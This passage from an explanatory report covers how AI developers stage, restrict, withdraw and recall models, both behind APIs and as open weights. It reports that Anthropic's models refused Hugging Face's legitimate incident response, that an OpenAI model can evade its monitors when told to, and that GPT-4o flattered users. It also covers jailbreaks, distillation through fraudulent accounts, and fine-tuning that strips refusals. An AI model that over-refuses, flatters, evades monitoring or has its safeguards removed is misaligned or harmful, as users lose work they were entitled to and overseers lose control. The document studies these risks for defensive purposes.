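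OpenAI lost some revenue and the work it had put into the model when it cancelled the release. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, so they lost nothing they already relied on, and OpenAI later offered them a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. However, cancelling a release only protects the public from the model as a product, and the developer still has to decide whether its own staff may use it.

### Staged release to vetted users

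Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its abilities had increased so much, with hacking the main concern. In tests, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write a program that exploited a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

In early April 2026, Anthropic instead gave the model to about 50 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could look for flaws in their own software. They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join. The new partners were in more than 15 countries and had to meet security requirements before joining. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack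 could affect more than 100 million people.

This kind of staged release lets the developer learn from a small group and gives defenders a head start on attackers. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the head start would be short. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need such tools. Even if only 200,000 did, the first 200 partners would be 0.1% of them.

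A trial with vetted users is a good way to find accidents and unwanted actions by the model. It gives much less evidence about deliberate misuse, because the developer has chosen users who are unlikely to attempt it.

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two levels above ordinary access. OpenAI describes the first, Daybreak Blue, as a starting point for most security teams. Under Blue, some models refuse fewer of these teams' requests, such as requests for help analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations that test defences by attacking them with permission, and includes models specialised for this work. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and must prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Even approved users get the standard refusals unless they switch Daybreak on.

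Access may not widen on schedule. When OpenAI announced Astra, it planned to give a small group the full hacking abilities first, then extend access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident in the safeguards. When GPT-6.2 Astra became available, Daybreak Blue users were still subject to the standard safeguards on both Astra models. A staged release should hold back access if the evidence does not yet support widening it, but this leaves many legitimate defenders waiting.

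A developer can let more organisations benefit from a model without giving them access to it. Under a partner programme that OpenAI expanded in August, security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cisco can use Daybreak models to protect their clients. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that partners do not pass their access on to clients. OpenAI then vets a few partners instead of thousands of clients, although each partner becomes a more attractive target for hackers.

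Developers can also stage a release by country. OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, to vetted companies in the United States from 16 April 2026 and to eligible organisations worldwide from 11 September. Under the conditions in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have their own controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved staff in secure systems. OpenAI says a related programme, Rosalind Biodefense, pays for access for trusted developers who build defences against biological threats.

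### A weaker version for the public

A developer can also release a dangerous model to everyone with its riskiest abilities blocked. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that flagged risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer the flagged requests instead. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

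Anthropic had planned to try its new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model, according to a statement Willison quoted. A week before releasing Fable 5, it wrote that no developer it knew of had safeguards both strong and precise enough for a model like Mythos. Anthropic partly avoided this problem with Fable 5 by giving up precision. The model's classifiers deliberately blocked many probably harmless requests, so a dangerous request would have to look very safe to get through.

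A classifier that blocks dangerous requests will also block some harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others will stop 990 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. If the developer makes it stricter, so that it catches 99.9% but wrongly flags 3%, it will stop nine more dangerous requests and about 200,000 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage those nine requests could do. Sending flagged requests to an older model makes wrongly flagging them less disruptive, because most of these users still get a useful answer.

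False alarms may do the most harm to the people the developer wants to help. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond. Forlini reports that Anthropic's models refused, so Hugging Face used an open Chinese model instead. A developer can reduce this problem by setting restrictions according to each user's risk. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more kinds of request from users the company had flagged as high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

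A weaker version of this kind still has the dangerous abilities, unlike a model trained on filtered data, so someone who gets past the classifiers can use them. Anthropic nevertheless kept the arrangement. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are also one model with different safeguards.

### Corrections after release

O'Brien, Ee and Williams call interventions after a release "deployment corrections" and group them into five kinds. The speeds in the table are rough estimates for a developer that has prepared its controls in advance.

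| Correction | Typical trigger | Speed once the developer decides | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | An account shows signs of misuse | Minutes | People blocked by mistake, and customers of a blocked business |
| Limit frequency | Misuse that needs many requests | Minutes | Honest customers with heavy use |
| Restrict capabilities | A bypassed safeguard or a dangerous kind of answer | Hours for a new system prompt, weeks for a new classifier | People with harmless requests on similar subjects |
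| Restrict uses | The model is unreliable where mistakes are serious | Days or longer, because customers must comply | Businesses and services in the restricted field |
| Shut down | Severe harm, or a fault that narrower measures cannot contain | Minutes to hours | Everyone who relies on the model |

A developer can restrict users with a blocklist, which excludes named accounts, or with an allowlist, which excludes everyone else. An allowlist is useful when the developer does not know who the attackers are. Both require reliable information about customers. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a US government order required it to exclude foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it removed the models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects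 that this meant recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

Frequency limits work against misuse that depends on volume, but not against a person who needs only five dangerous answers. Suppose someone wants to generate 100,000 fraudulent messages, one per request, and the limit is 50 requests an hour per account. This would take 83 days with one account but only two hours with 1,000 accounts.

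To restrict a model's capabilities, the developer can filter its answers, limit how much text it considers at once, reset long conversations, stop customers from fine-tuning it, or prevent it from setting its own sub-goals. The developer can also train the model to refuse certain requests, but this takes longer and requires new tests. To restrict the model's uses, the developer can ban it from a field such as medical care or replace it with versions that each do only one job. A ban is hard to enforce if the developer does not know what its customers' products do.

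A shutdown may have to include older versions of the model if the developer cannot tell whether they share the fault. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest keeping the model offline until independent reviewers approve its return, and they list destroying the model as the most drastic option. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models.

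To show when a full shutdown makes sense, O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company whose filters stop working because attackers have used a leaked rival model to develop ways around them. The company considers limiting access to an allowlist of trusted customers, but decides against it because the leaked model is good enough at hacking to break into those customers' accounts.

### Preparing, monitoring, executing and recovering

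O'Brien and colleagues adapt a four-step process from cybersecurity. In the preparation step, the developer works out what could go wrong, decides what evidence would trigger each correction, builds the controls and names the people who may use them. They suggest giving the work to a security operations centre, a team usually on duty day and night. Companies that host the model need to adopt the same procedures.

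The team must then look for problems that testing missed, by studying records of the model's use and outside information such as online discussions of new ways to get past safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated monitoring, employees, complaints from users, regulators and the press among the ways the company learns about incidents. This variety matters because an automated monitor finds only what its designers thought to look for.

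Some misuse is visible only across many requests, so the developer has to store the requests. Anthropic requires customers of its Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days by default, and introduced the same requirement for Fable 5. The company acknowledges that this policy harms its relations with customers. It is preparing a system that would store the data with the customer and run the safety checks there automatically.

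OpenAI monitors for unwanted actions by the model itself whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, as it does when its own staff use the model. It also warns that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when testers instruct it to, so monitoring cannot be the only trigger for a correction.

The team also has to judge how serious a report is. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic began drafting a shared system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for scoring jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes judging a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that works on the first try and is already online would get a faster response than one that needs an expert and gives little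 help.

When developers correct a released model, their staff have to notify the authorities and customers and help customers move to an alternative, as well as change settings. Recovery includes finding the cause of the problem, repairing the model or its safeguards, testing the repair and restoring the service. O'Brien and colleagues add that the developer may owe customers some remedy for the interruption.

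Restoring access to a model can take much longer than withdrawing it, as the case of Fable 5 shows. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on 12 June and announced the same day that it was removing access. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had used a jailbreak to make the model identify software flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked this technique more than 99% of the time, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline.

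Discussions with the government took up much of that time. Anthropic argued that the withdrawal was unnecessary because weaker models could find the same flaws. The repair also created a lasting problem, because the new classifier flagged more harmless programming requests. To recover fully, a developer has to keep refining such a fix after restoring service.

### Customers who depend on the model

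O'Brien and colleagues give two early examples of models that companies withdrew quickly. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it had become offensive, and Meta removed Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it produced made-up information. Neither had been available long enough for many businesses to depend on it.

For models that people depend on, they advise developers to arrange fallbacks in advance, such as a less capable model or a human who takes over the work. Customers in critical services should get help first when a model goes offline, and the developer may exempt them from milder restrictions. In another of their hypothetical cases, a company caps the number of requests for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services.

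A fallback also needs enough capacity. Suppose an emergency call centre uses a model to help it handle 200 calls an hour, and its staff can handle only 120 without the model. After a six-hour shutdown, 480 callers would be waiting. The centre would need extra staff on call or a second model it had already tested, preferably from another company in case the first company's whole service failed.

When there is no emergency, the developer can give customers notice before withdrawing a model. For example, OpenAI has told customers that it will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older cybersecurity model, from its API on 1 February 2027, and advises them to move to a newer model first. In an emergency there may be no time for notice, but customers who know from their contracts that access can change suddenly are more likely to build products that can work without a particular model.

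### GPT-4o's flattering update in April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o, and by Friday everyone had it. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own checks had made the problem clear, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

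OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday. Detecting the problem took about three days from the start of the update, and correcting it took less than two.

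OpenAI could use both corrections, and it was sensible to change the system prompt before rolling back the update. A new system prompt is fast but unreliable, because the weights still have the same tendency. Rolling back takes longer but removes the update entirely.

OpenAI could have found the fault before the release. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and its other tests looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but this was weak evidence because people often enjoy flattery. The update had also used "thumbs up" ratings as a training signal, so relying on users' approval in the trial partly repeated the mistake that had caused the fault. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over this kind of behaviour even when the measurements look good.

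Few people objected to the rollback. The update was only days old, many users disliked it, and they could return to a familiar version.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

Removing GPT-4o itself was much harder. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day without warning. API customers kept access, but many ChatGPT users protested. Some had built their work around the model, and others missed its warmth and compared losing it to losing a friend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the next day to bring it back for paying users, and it returned within days.

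On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would again remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some users protested again, but this time the company went ahead, about six months after it first removed the model.

The first removal of GPT-4o was a product decision, so OpenAI spent no time detecting a problem. It switched the model off quickly, and the delay came from people who did not want to lose it. A developer could face the same resistance when it has a safety reason to withdraw a model. By November 2025, OpenAI faced several lawsuits alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides or delusions. If a model harms some users by encouraging them to depend on it, the people most at risk may be among those most opposed to its withdrawal.

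A small share of users can still be many people, since 0.1% of 100 million daily users, for example, is 100,000. The second removal was probably easier because users had two weeks' notice and longer to try the replacement. A developer can similarly prepare for an urgent withdrawal by encouraging users to move off an old model before it has to be withdrawn.

### Grok's image tools in January 2026

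In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok made and publicly posted pictures of real women, and some of children, in bikinis or transparent clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

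The problem was easy to detect because anyone on X could see the pictures. Yet X did not restrict the feature until 9 January, when it began allowing only paying subscribers to request images in replies to Grok on X. This did not fix the tool, which still made the images for subscribers, and people who did not pay could still use Grok's separate app. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. By then several governments had opened investigations or blocked Grok.

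Even the second restriction was incomplete. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still received sexualised images in response to most of their requests.

The company could presumably have switched off image editing within hours, so most of the delay came from deciding to do it. Musk resisted publicly and accused critics of looking for an excuse for censorship. At the estimated rate, each day of delay meant about 270,000 more images. X would have done better to follow the order OpenAI used for GPT-4o: disable image editing of real people at once, accept that this would also block harmless edits, and restore them after building and testing a more precise filter.

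### Copies that cloud partners serve

Many businesses use a model through a cloud company instead of the developer's own service. For example, Fable 5 was available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, it had not yet re-enabled access through these partners. A correction or repair may therefore reach some customers later than others.

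A partner's delay in stopping a model can matter a great deal. Suppose a model receives a million requests an hour, 30% of them through a partner. The developer stops its own service in five minutes, but the partner takes six hours. After the decision to stop, the model would answer about 58,000 more requests on the developer's service and 1.8 million through the partner.

Developers need a current list of every place that serves the model and the name it has there. For example, OpenAI's Daybreak models have their own identifiers on Amazon's Bedrock service, so a block that covered only the names on OpenAI's own API could miss them. Developers also need to know who keeps the usage records, because a partner that serves the model may be the only company that can identify the affected customers. Shutdown drills should include these partners, because they may not be able to shut the model down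 quickly even if the contract allows the developer to demand it.

### What withdrawal cannot reach

X could stop Grok from making more images, but people had already saved and shared earlier ones. The rollback of GPT-4o did not reverse decisions that users had made with its encouragement.

The developer's next options depend on the kind of harm. If a model has revealed a software vulnerability, the software's makers can patch it, and the information becomes less dangerous as people install the patch. There is no comparable fix for a method of making a dangerous biological virus. Usage records help in both cases because the developer can use them to find out who received an answer and warn the people it might affect.

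A rival company can also train its own model on the released model's answers, a practice called distillation. It writes many questions on the skills it wants, such as programming or using tools, collects the answers, removes the bad ones and fine-tunes its model on the rest. If it collects the answers without permission, it can spread the questions over many accounts so that none stands out.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had done this with Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. Google reported the same month that it had found a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying the reasoning of its Gemini models.

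Anthropic's totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so a limit on each account would have done little. The developer has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details or thousands of similar questions, and check identities more carefully. According to TechSpot, Anthropic built monitoring for distillation into Fable 5.

Withdrawal may also come too late. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If a developer discovered a dangerous ability a week after release and withdrew the model, others could already have collected a large number of its answers.

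The number of exchanges does not measure how much the rival models improved, and distillation transfers some skills better than others. But a distilled model may lack the original's safeguards, and the original developer cannot control it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all publish the weights of many of their models, so abilities copied through a closed API can end up in models that anyone can download.

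## Open-weight release: what can be done before and after the weights are published

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all the corrections it could make to a model behind an API. It can't block an account, tighten a classifier or bring back an older version, because other people are running the model on their own machines. Most of its options therefore come before publication.

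### What publication gives away

People who download the weights can run the model without being monitored and leave out any content filter that the developer published with it. They can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of open-weight text models this way. With more training, users can add skills the original model lacked.

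Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more likely to answer harmful requests. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents may make it less safe without noticing.

Modified copies spread in turn, so by the time a model reaches its final user, several people in different countries may have altered it, and any of them could have added a hidden fault. This makes it hard to work out who is responsible for harm, and the original developer may not know the copy exists.

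### Testing a deliberately dangerous version

Ordinary pre-release tests examine the model in the form the developer plans to publish. For open weights, such tests reveal little about misuse, because an attacker can change the model. OpenAI therefore made dangerous versions of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before it published the weights in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, High means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

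*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which simulated an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. The researchers used RL to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities hardly changed.

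They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in each field. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser, answer specialist questions and find mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking contests and blocked the websites that contained the solutions.

The researchers compared the results with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of the company's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. None of the models completed an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as stopping too soon.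 OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model was below High in both fields. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

This test is much better than counting refusals, and Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported such a test before release. But the safety margin in biology was uncertain. OpenAI had recently begun to treat ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more training data, better tools or further pretraining might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than their version.

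Once the weights are published, the developer can no longer restrict them, and attackers can apply methods invented years later. A developer should therefore publish a model only if the fine-tuned version is well below the threshold.

### Delay, smaller models and API access first

If a test gives a worrying result, the developer can delay publishing the weights. The Chinese company Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Z.ai wanted to strengthen the safeguards first and published the weights on 28 August. On one test of exploiting flaws, the model scored 54.4, compared with 24.4 for its predecessor.

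The delay did not produce strong safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. The comparison is also somewhat uneven because Anthropic can surround Claude with protections that an open model's users could remove. Users could have removed even perfect refusals from GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning it.

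A delay before release is more useful if the developer uses the time for protections that last after the weights are published. For example, the developer could give software makers early access to the model so they can find and repair flaws in their own products, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Those repairs remain in place however users later modify the model.

The developer can also publish a smaller model and keep the large one behind an API. The small model will usually be less capable, but more people can run it. VentureBeat notes that Google's Gemma family, which includes a version with 270 million parameters, suits phones and laptops. Cornelißen says GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, which is far more than an ordinary computer has, though a criminal group could rent a machine that large. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach High if progress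 continues at a similar pace. A developer therefore needs to test a small model's abilities instead of assuming that its size makes it safe.

A narrower model is weak in the subjects that worry the developer most, for example because the developer filtered them out of the pretraining data. A model can also be narrow because of what the developer trains it to do. Amazon (2026) designed its open-weight model Ergo for software and office work. Ergo scored 74% on a software engineering test but 21% on a science test, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 68%. This kind of narrowness would not help much against hacking, which draws on the same skills as software engineering.

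Releasing the model through an API first lets the developer watch how people use it while withdrawal is still possible. Meta plans for open release as a separate type of deployment and updates its published risk report when a closed model becomes open. The update matters because any part of the earlier assessment that relied on the API's filters no longer applies. The developer can also let customers fine-tune the model through the API. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer preparing for open release would not want to restrict the fine-tuning data much, since it wants to see realistic misuse. However, an attacker can avoid being observed at this stage by waiting until the weights are published.

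A few options fall between an API and full publication, but none is ready for frontier models. A developer could publish most of the network and keep a few layers on its own servers. Users would then have to contact the servers for every token, which is slow, and they might be able to reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods for this work only on models with tens of millions of parameters.

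### How well tamper resistance holds

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards survive later changes to the weights. Papers introducing these methods often report that the safeguards withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. According to Casper and colleagues, however, even the best defences of this kind withstand only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them.

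One reason for the difference is that an attack can fail when its settings, such as the learning rate, are badly chosen. Hossain and colleagues therefore tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model and an attack. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests, and counted only attacks after which it kept at least 90% of its original score on a general-knowledge test. Without that condition, an attack could appear to succeed by producing a model that agrees to everything but is too damaged to help.

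For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. The most resistant defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model got only about 18% on the general knowledge test, against 45% without the defence. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Few developers would publish a model this damaged. In shorter tests, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to alter.

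The researchers themselves also built seven defences into three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks without damaging the model. Some worked better against a much weaker attack, which lasted at most 64 steps and used data that was 2% harmful. After the researchers adjusted its settings, one defence cut a model's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Tamper-resistant training may therefore protect a company that fine-tunes on data with a few bad examples, though it does not stop a determined attacker.

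*TamperBench* examined only defences that make a model refuse. Filtering the pretraining data lasts longer than these defences, but in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found that none of their defences, including filtering combined with further training, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it relevant documents. On this evidence, a developer should assume that somebody will remove the refusals, and decide whether it would publish the model without them.

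### What a developer can still do after release

Removing the files from the official page takes minutes and stops new downloads from there, but it doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded or uploaded elsewhere.

A developer that wants more control over how others use its model has to write the licence conditions before release. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants irrevocable permission to use and modify it. OpenAI could publish a later version on stricter terms but could not withdraw that permission for the first one. Licence conditions may restrain a large company that fears a lawsuit, but they do not restrain a criminal who ignores licences.

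Releasing a corrected version helps more when the fault harms the model's own users, as when the model writes insecure code, because those users have a good reason to switch. If the fault is that the model will help attackers, they have a good reason to keep the old version. People who have built their own variants from the faulty weights must also repeat their work on the new ones, and some will not.

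A public warning is quick and inexpensive, and it can reach people with copies of the model whom the developer could not contact individually. It works best when it includes steps users can take to protect themselves, such as not using the model for certain tasks. But attackers can learn from a detailed warning about a dangerous ability which old version to look for. In that case, the developer can privately warn the people who could reduce the harm, such as the makers of vulnerable software, before publishing details.

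Asking hosting companies to stop serving the model may reduce use the most. Many people use large open models through these companies because they lack the hardware to run them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights. If 20 companies handled 90% of a model's use and all of them agreed to stop, most users would lose access within days, although anyone with a copy and enough hardware could keep running it.

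The hosts also have to recognise the model, which may have been renamed or altered. Some researchers hide an identifying pattern, or watermark, in the weights, and others have reconstructed a family tree of models from their weights alone. These methods could help, but Casper and colleagues note that large hosting platforms still struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

### Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2

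On 15 April 2024, researchers at Microsoft announced WizardLM-2, an open-weight language model. Within hours, Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) reports that company policy required the Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication. In a statement reproduced by Android Authority, the team apologised for accidentally missing the required toxicity test, saying it had not released a model for months and did not know the new process well.

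404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to the same two sites. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, was also still offering it after Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so someone searching for the official name could have missed it.

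Microsoft could hardly have reacted faster, which suggests that a developer cannot rely on reacting quickly after publication. A better safeguard would be a technical lock that prevents staff from uploading weights until the board has approved them. In this case the surviving copies probably did little harm, because Microsoft had missed a test but had not discovered a danger. WizardLM-2 was also a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, another company's open model, which meant that much of its ability was already public. But the copies would have spread just as easily if the missed test had been about weapons.

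### Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio

In late 2025, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, after Gemma generated false criminal accusations against US Senator Marsha Blackburn. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that developers could still use the model through Google's API. The weights had been public since 2024, according to a summary of The Register's *Defamation flap sees Google yank Gemma from AI Studio*, so people could also keep running their own copies.

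Google said it had built Gemma for developers and researchers, not to answer consumers' factual questions. Given that explanation, removing Gemma from AI Studio was a sensible limited measure. AI Studio is easy for beginners to use, and beginners are more likely than developers to believe a false answer. The removal reduced that risk without disrupting products that developers had built on the model.

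The removal did not meet Blackburn's demand, quoted by VentureBeat, that companies shut models down "until you can control it". Google could also have closed its API, but it had no way to shut down a small model on other people's laptops. The same false accusation could still appear in any product that used a downloaded copy.

### Why recall fails

A model is fully recalled only if every holder deletes every copy. If n holders each have one copy and independently delete it with probability p, the probability that they all delete it is pⁿ, and the expected number of copies remaining is n(1 − p).

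Suppose 1,000 people each have one copy of the weights, and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it. The chance that every copy is deleted is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and on average ten copies remain. For a 50% chance of eliminating them all, each person would need to have about a 99.93% chance of deleting their copy.

Real releases reach far more people. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Many of these were probably repeat downloads by the same users or their software. If only one in 100 came from a separate holder, one month would still create 30,000 holders, and 300 would still have copies after 99% complied.

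The calculation is simplified, because people do not decide independently. Thousands may delete their copies together if a large company or a government tells them to, so complete success is somewhat more likely than the formula suggests. But the holders most likely to refuse are those who want the model for the purpose that prompted the recall. If even one copy remains, somebody can upload the model again and the number of holders can grow back.

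A partial recall can still help. If a model is hard to find and no company will host it, a curious teenager may give up, and developers are less likely to build new products on it. A partial recall offers much less protection against a skilled group that needs only one copy.

### The case for openness

Publishing a model's weights makes it impossible to recall, but it also lets researchers study and change the weights and repeat each other's experiments without asking a company for permission. Casper and colleagues mention independent safety research on DeepSeek R1, which was close to the frontier when it came out. Hossain and colleagues could compare 21 models only because the weights were public, and their comparison is part of the evidence that open models are easy to alter.

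But weights alone give researchers an incomplete view. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. A researcher who finds a fault in such a model may be unable to find the cause. This is a reason to publish more about training, which a developer can do even without publishing weights.

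Open weights also help defenders, who can run the model on their own computers, keep confidential evidence there, and adapt the model for work that a commercial service might block. Hugging Face, for example, relied on an open Chinese model when it responded to the July 2026 break-in. Fasano and colleagues, who criticize GLM-5.3's release, accept that defenders can also use its abilities.

Whether defenders gain as much as attackers depends on the field. A software company can use a model to find a flaw, fix it and send the fix to millions of computers. Defending against a new virus may require vaccines and hospitals, which take far longer to prepare than a model takes to answer a question. The argument that open weights help defenders is therefore stronger for cybersecurity than for biology.

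Openness also spreads power. If only a few companies control the best models, they can decide who may use them, for what purposes and at what price. Mozilla gives the example of a Māori-language broadcaster in New Zealand that builds its own speech models, although the language has almost no commercial market. It also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose crop disease with a model that runs offline on a phone. Amazon reports that its customers want open weights so they can run models on their own hardware and adapt them to their own data.

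Users of an open model are also safe from a sudden withdrawal. Anthropic's customers lost Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in 2026 after a government order, but nobody could have taken away a downloaded model so easily. This is a serious advantage for a hospital that depends on a model, but it also prevents the developer from stopping a dangerous one.

Amazon and Mozilla have their own reasons to favour openness, as Anthropic has to favour closed models. The benefits of openness are still real, and most come from models far below any dangerous threshold. They justify publishing many models, but publishing one that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon would need a far stronger case.

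### Whether one more release adds little risk

Supporters of a release often argue that its marginal risk (the risk it adds) is low because attackers can already use similar public models. OpenAI made this argument for gpt-oss. It compared a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with other open models that it had not fine-tuned in the same way, which probably made the added risk look larger than it was.

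The size of the gap between open and closed models depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months.

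Other measures show a larger gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model was 6 to 7 months behind in hacking. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests may be a better guide, because developers can prepare their models for public tests, deliberately or not. All these figures leave out unreleased models, which may be further ahead.

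Publishing a model's weights can add significant risk even when closed models of similar ability are already available. An attacker who uses a closed model has to get past its safeguards without losing their account, and the company can respond. An attacker who uses an open model can avoid these obstacles. A new open model is therefore best compared with the most capable model that is already open, after that older model has been fine-tuned to remove its refusals.

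By that standard, many releases add little. Ergo is behind Kimi K3.1 Pro overall, and anyone could already download Kimi. But a model that is behind overall can still be ahead in one subject. Amazon reports that, on its own set of software tasks, Ergo beat every other open model, scoring 65% to Kimi's 59%. A developer therefore has to make the comparison separately for each dangerous ability.

The argument fails for a model that outperforms earlier open models in a dangerous field, as GLM-5.3 did in hacking. It was slightly better than Claude Fable 5 at finding flaws but worse at exploiting them, according to Z.ai's own figures. Z.ai published the weights less than five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because of similar abilities, which left defenders less time to prepare.

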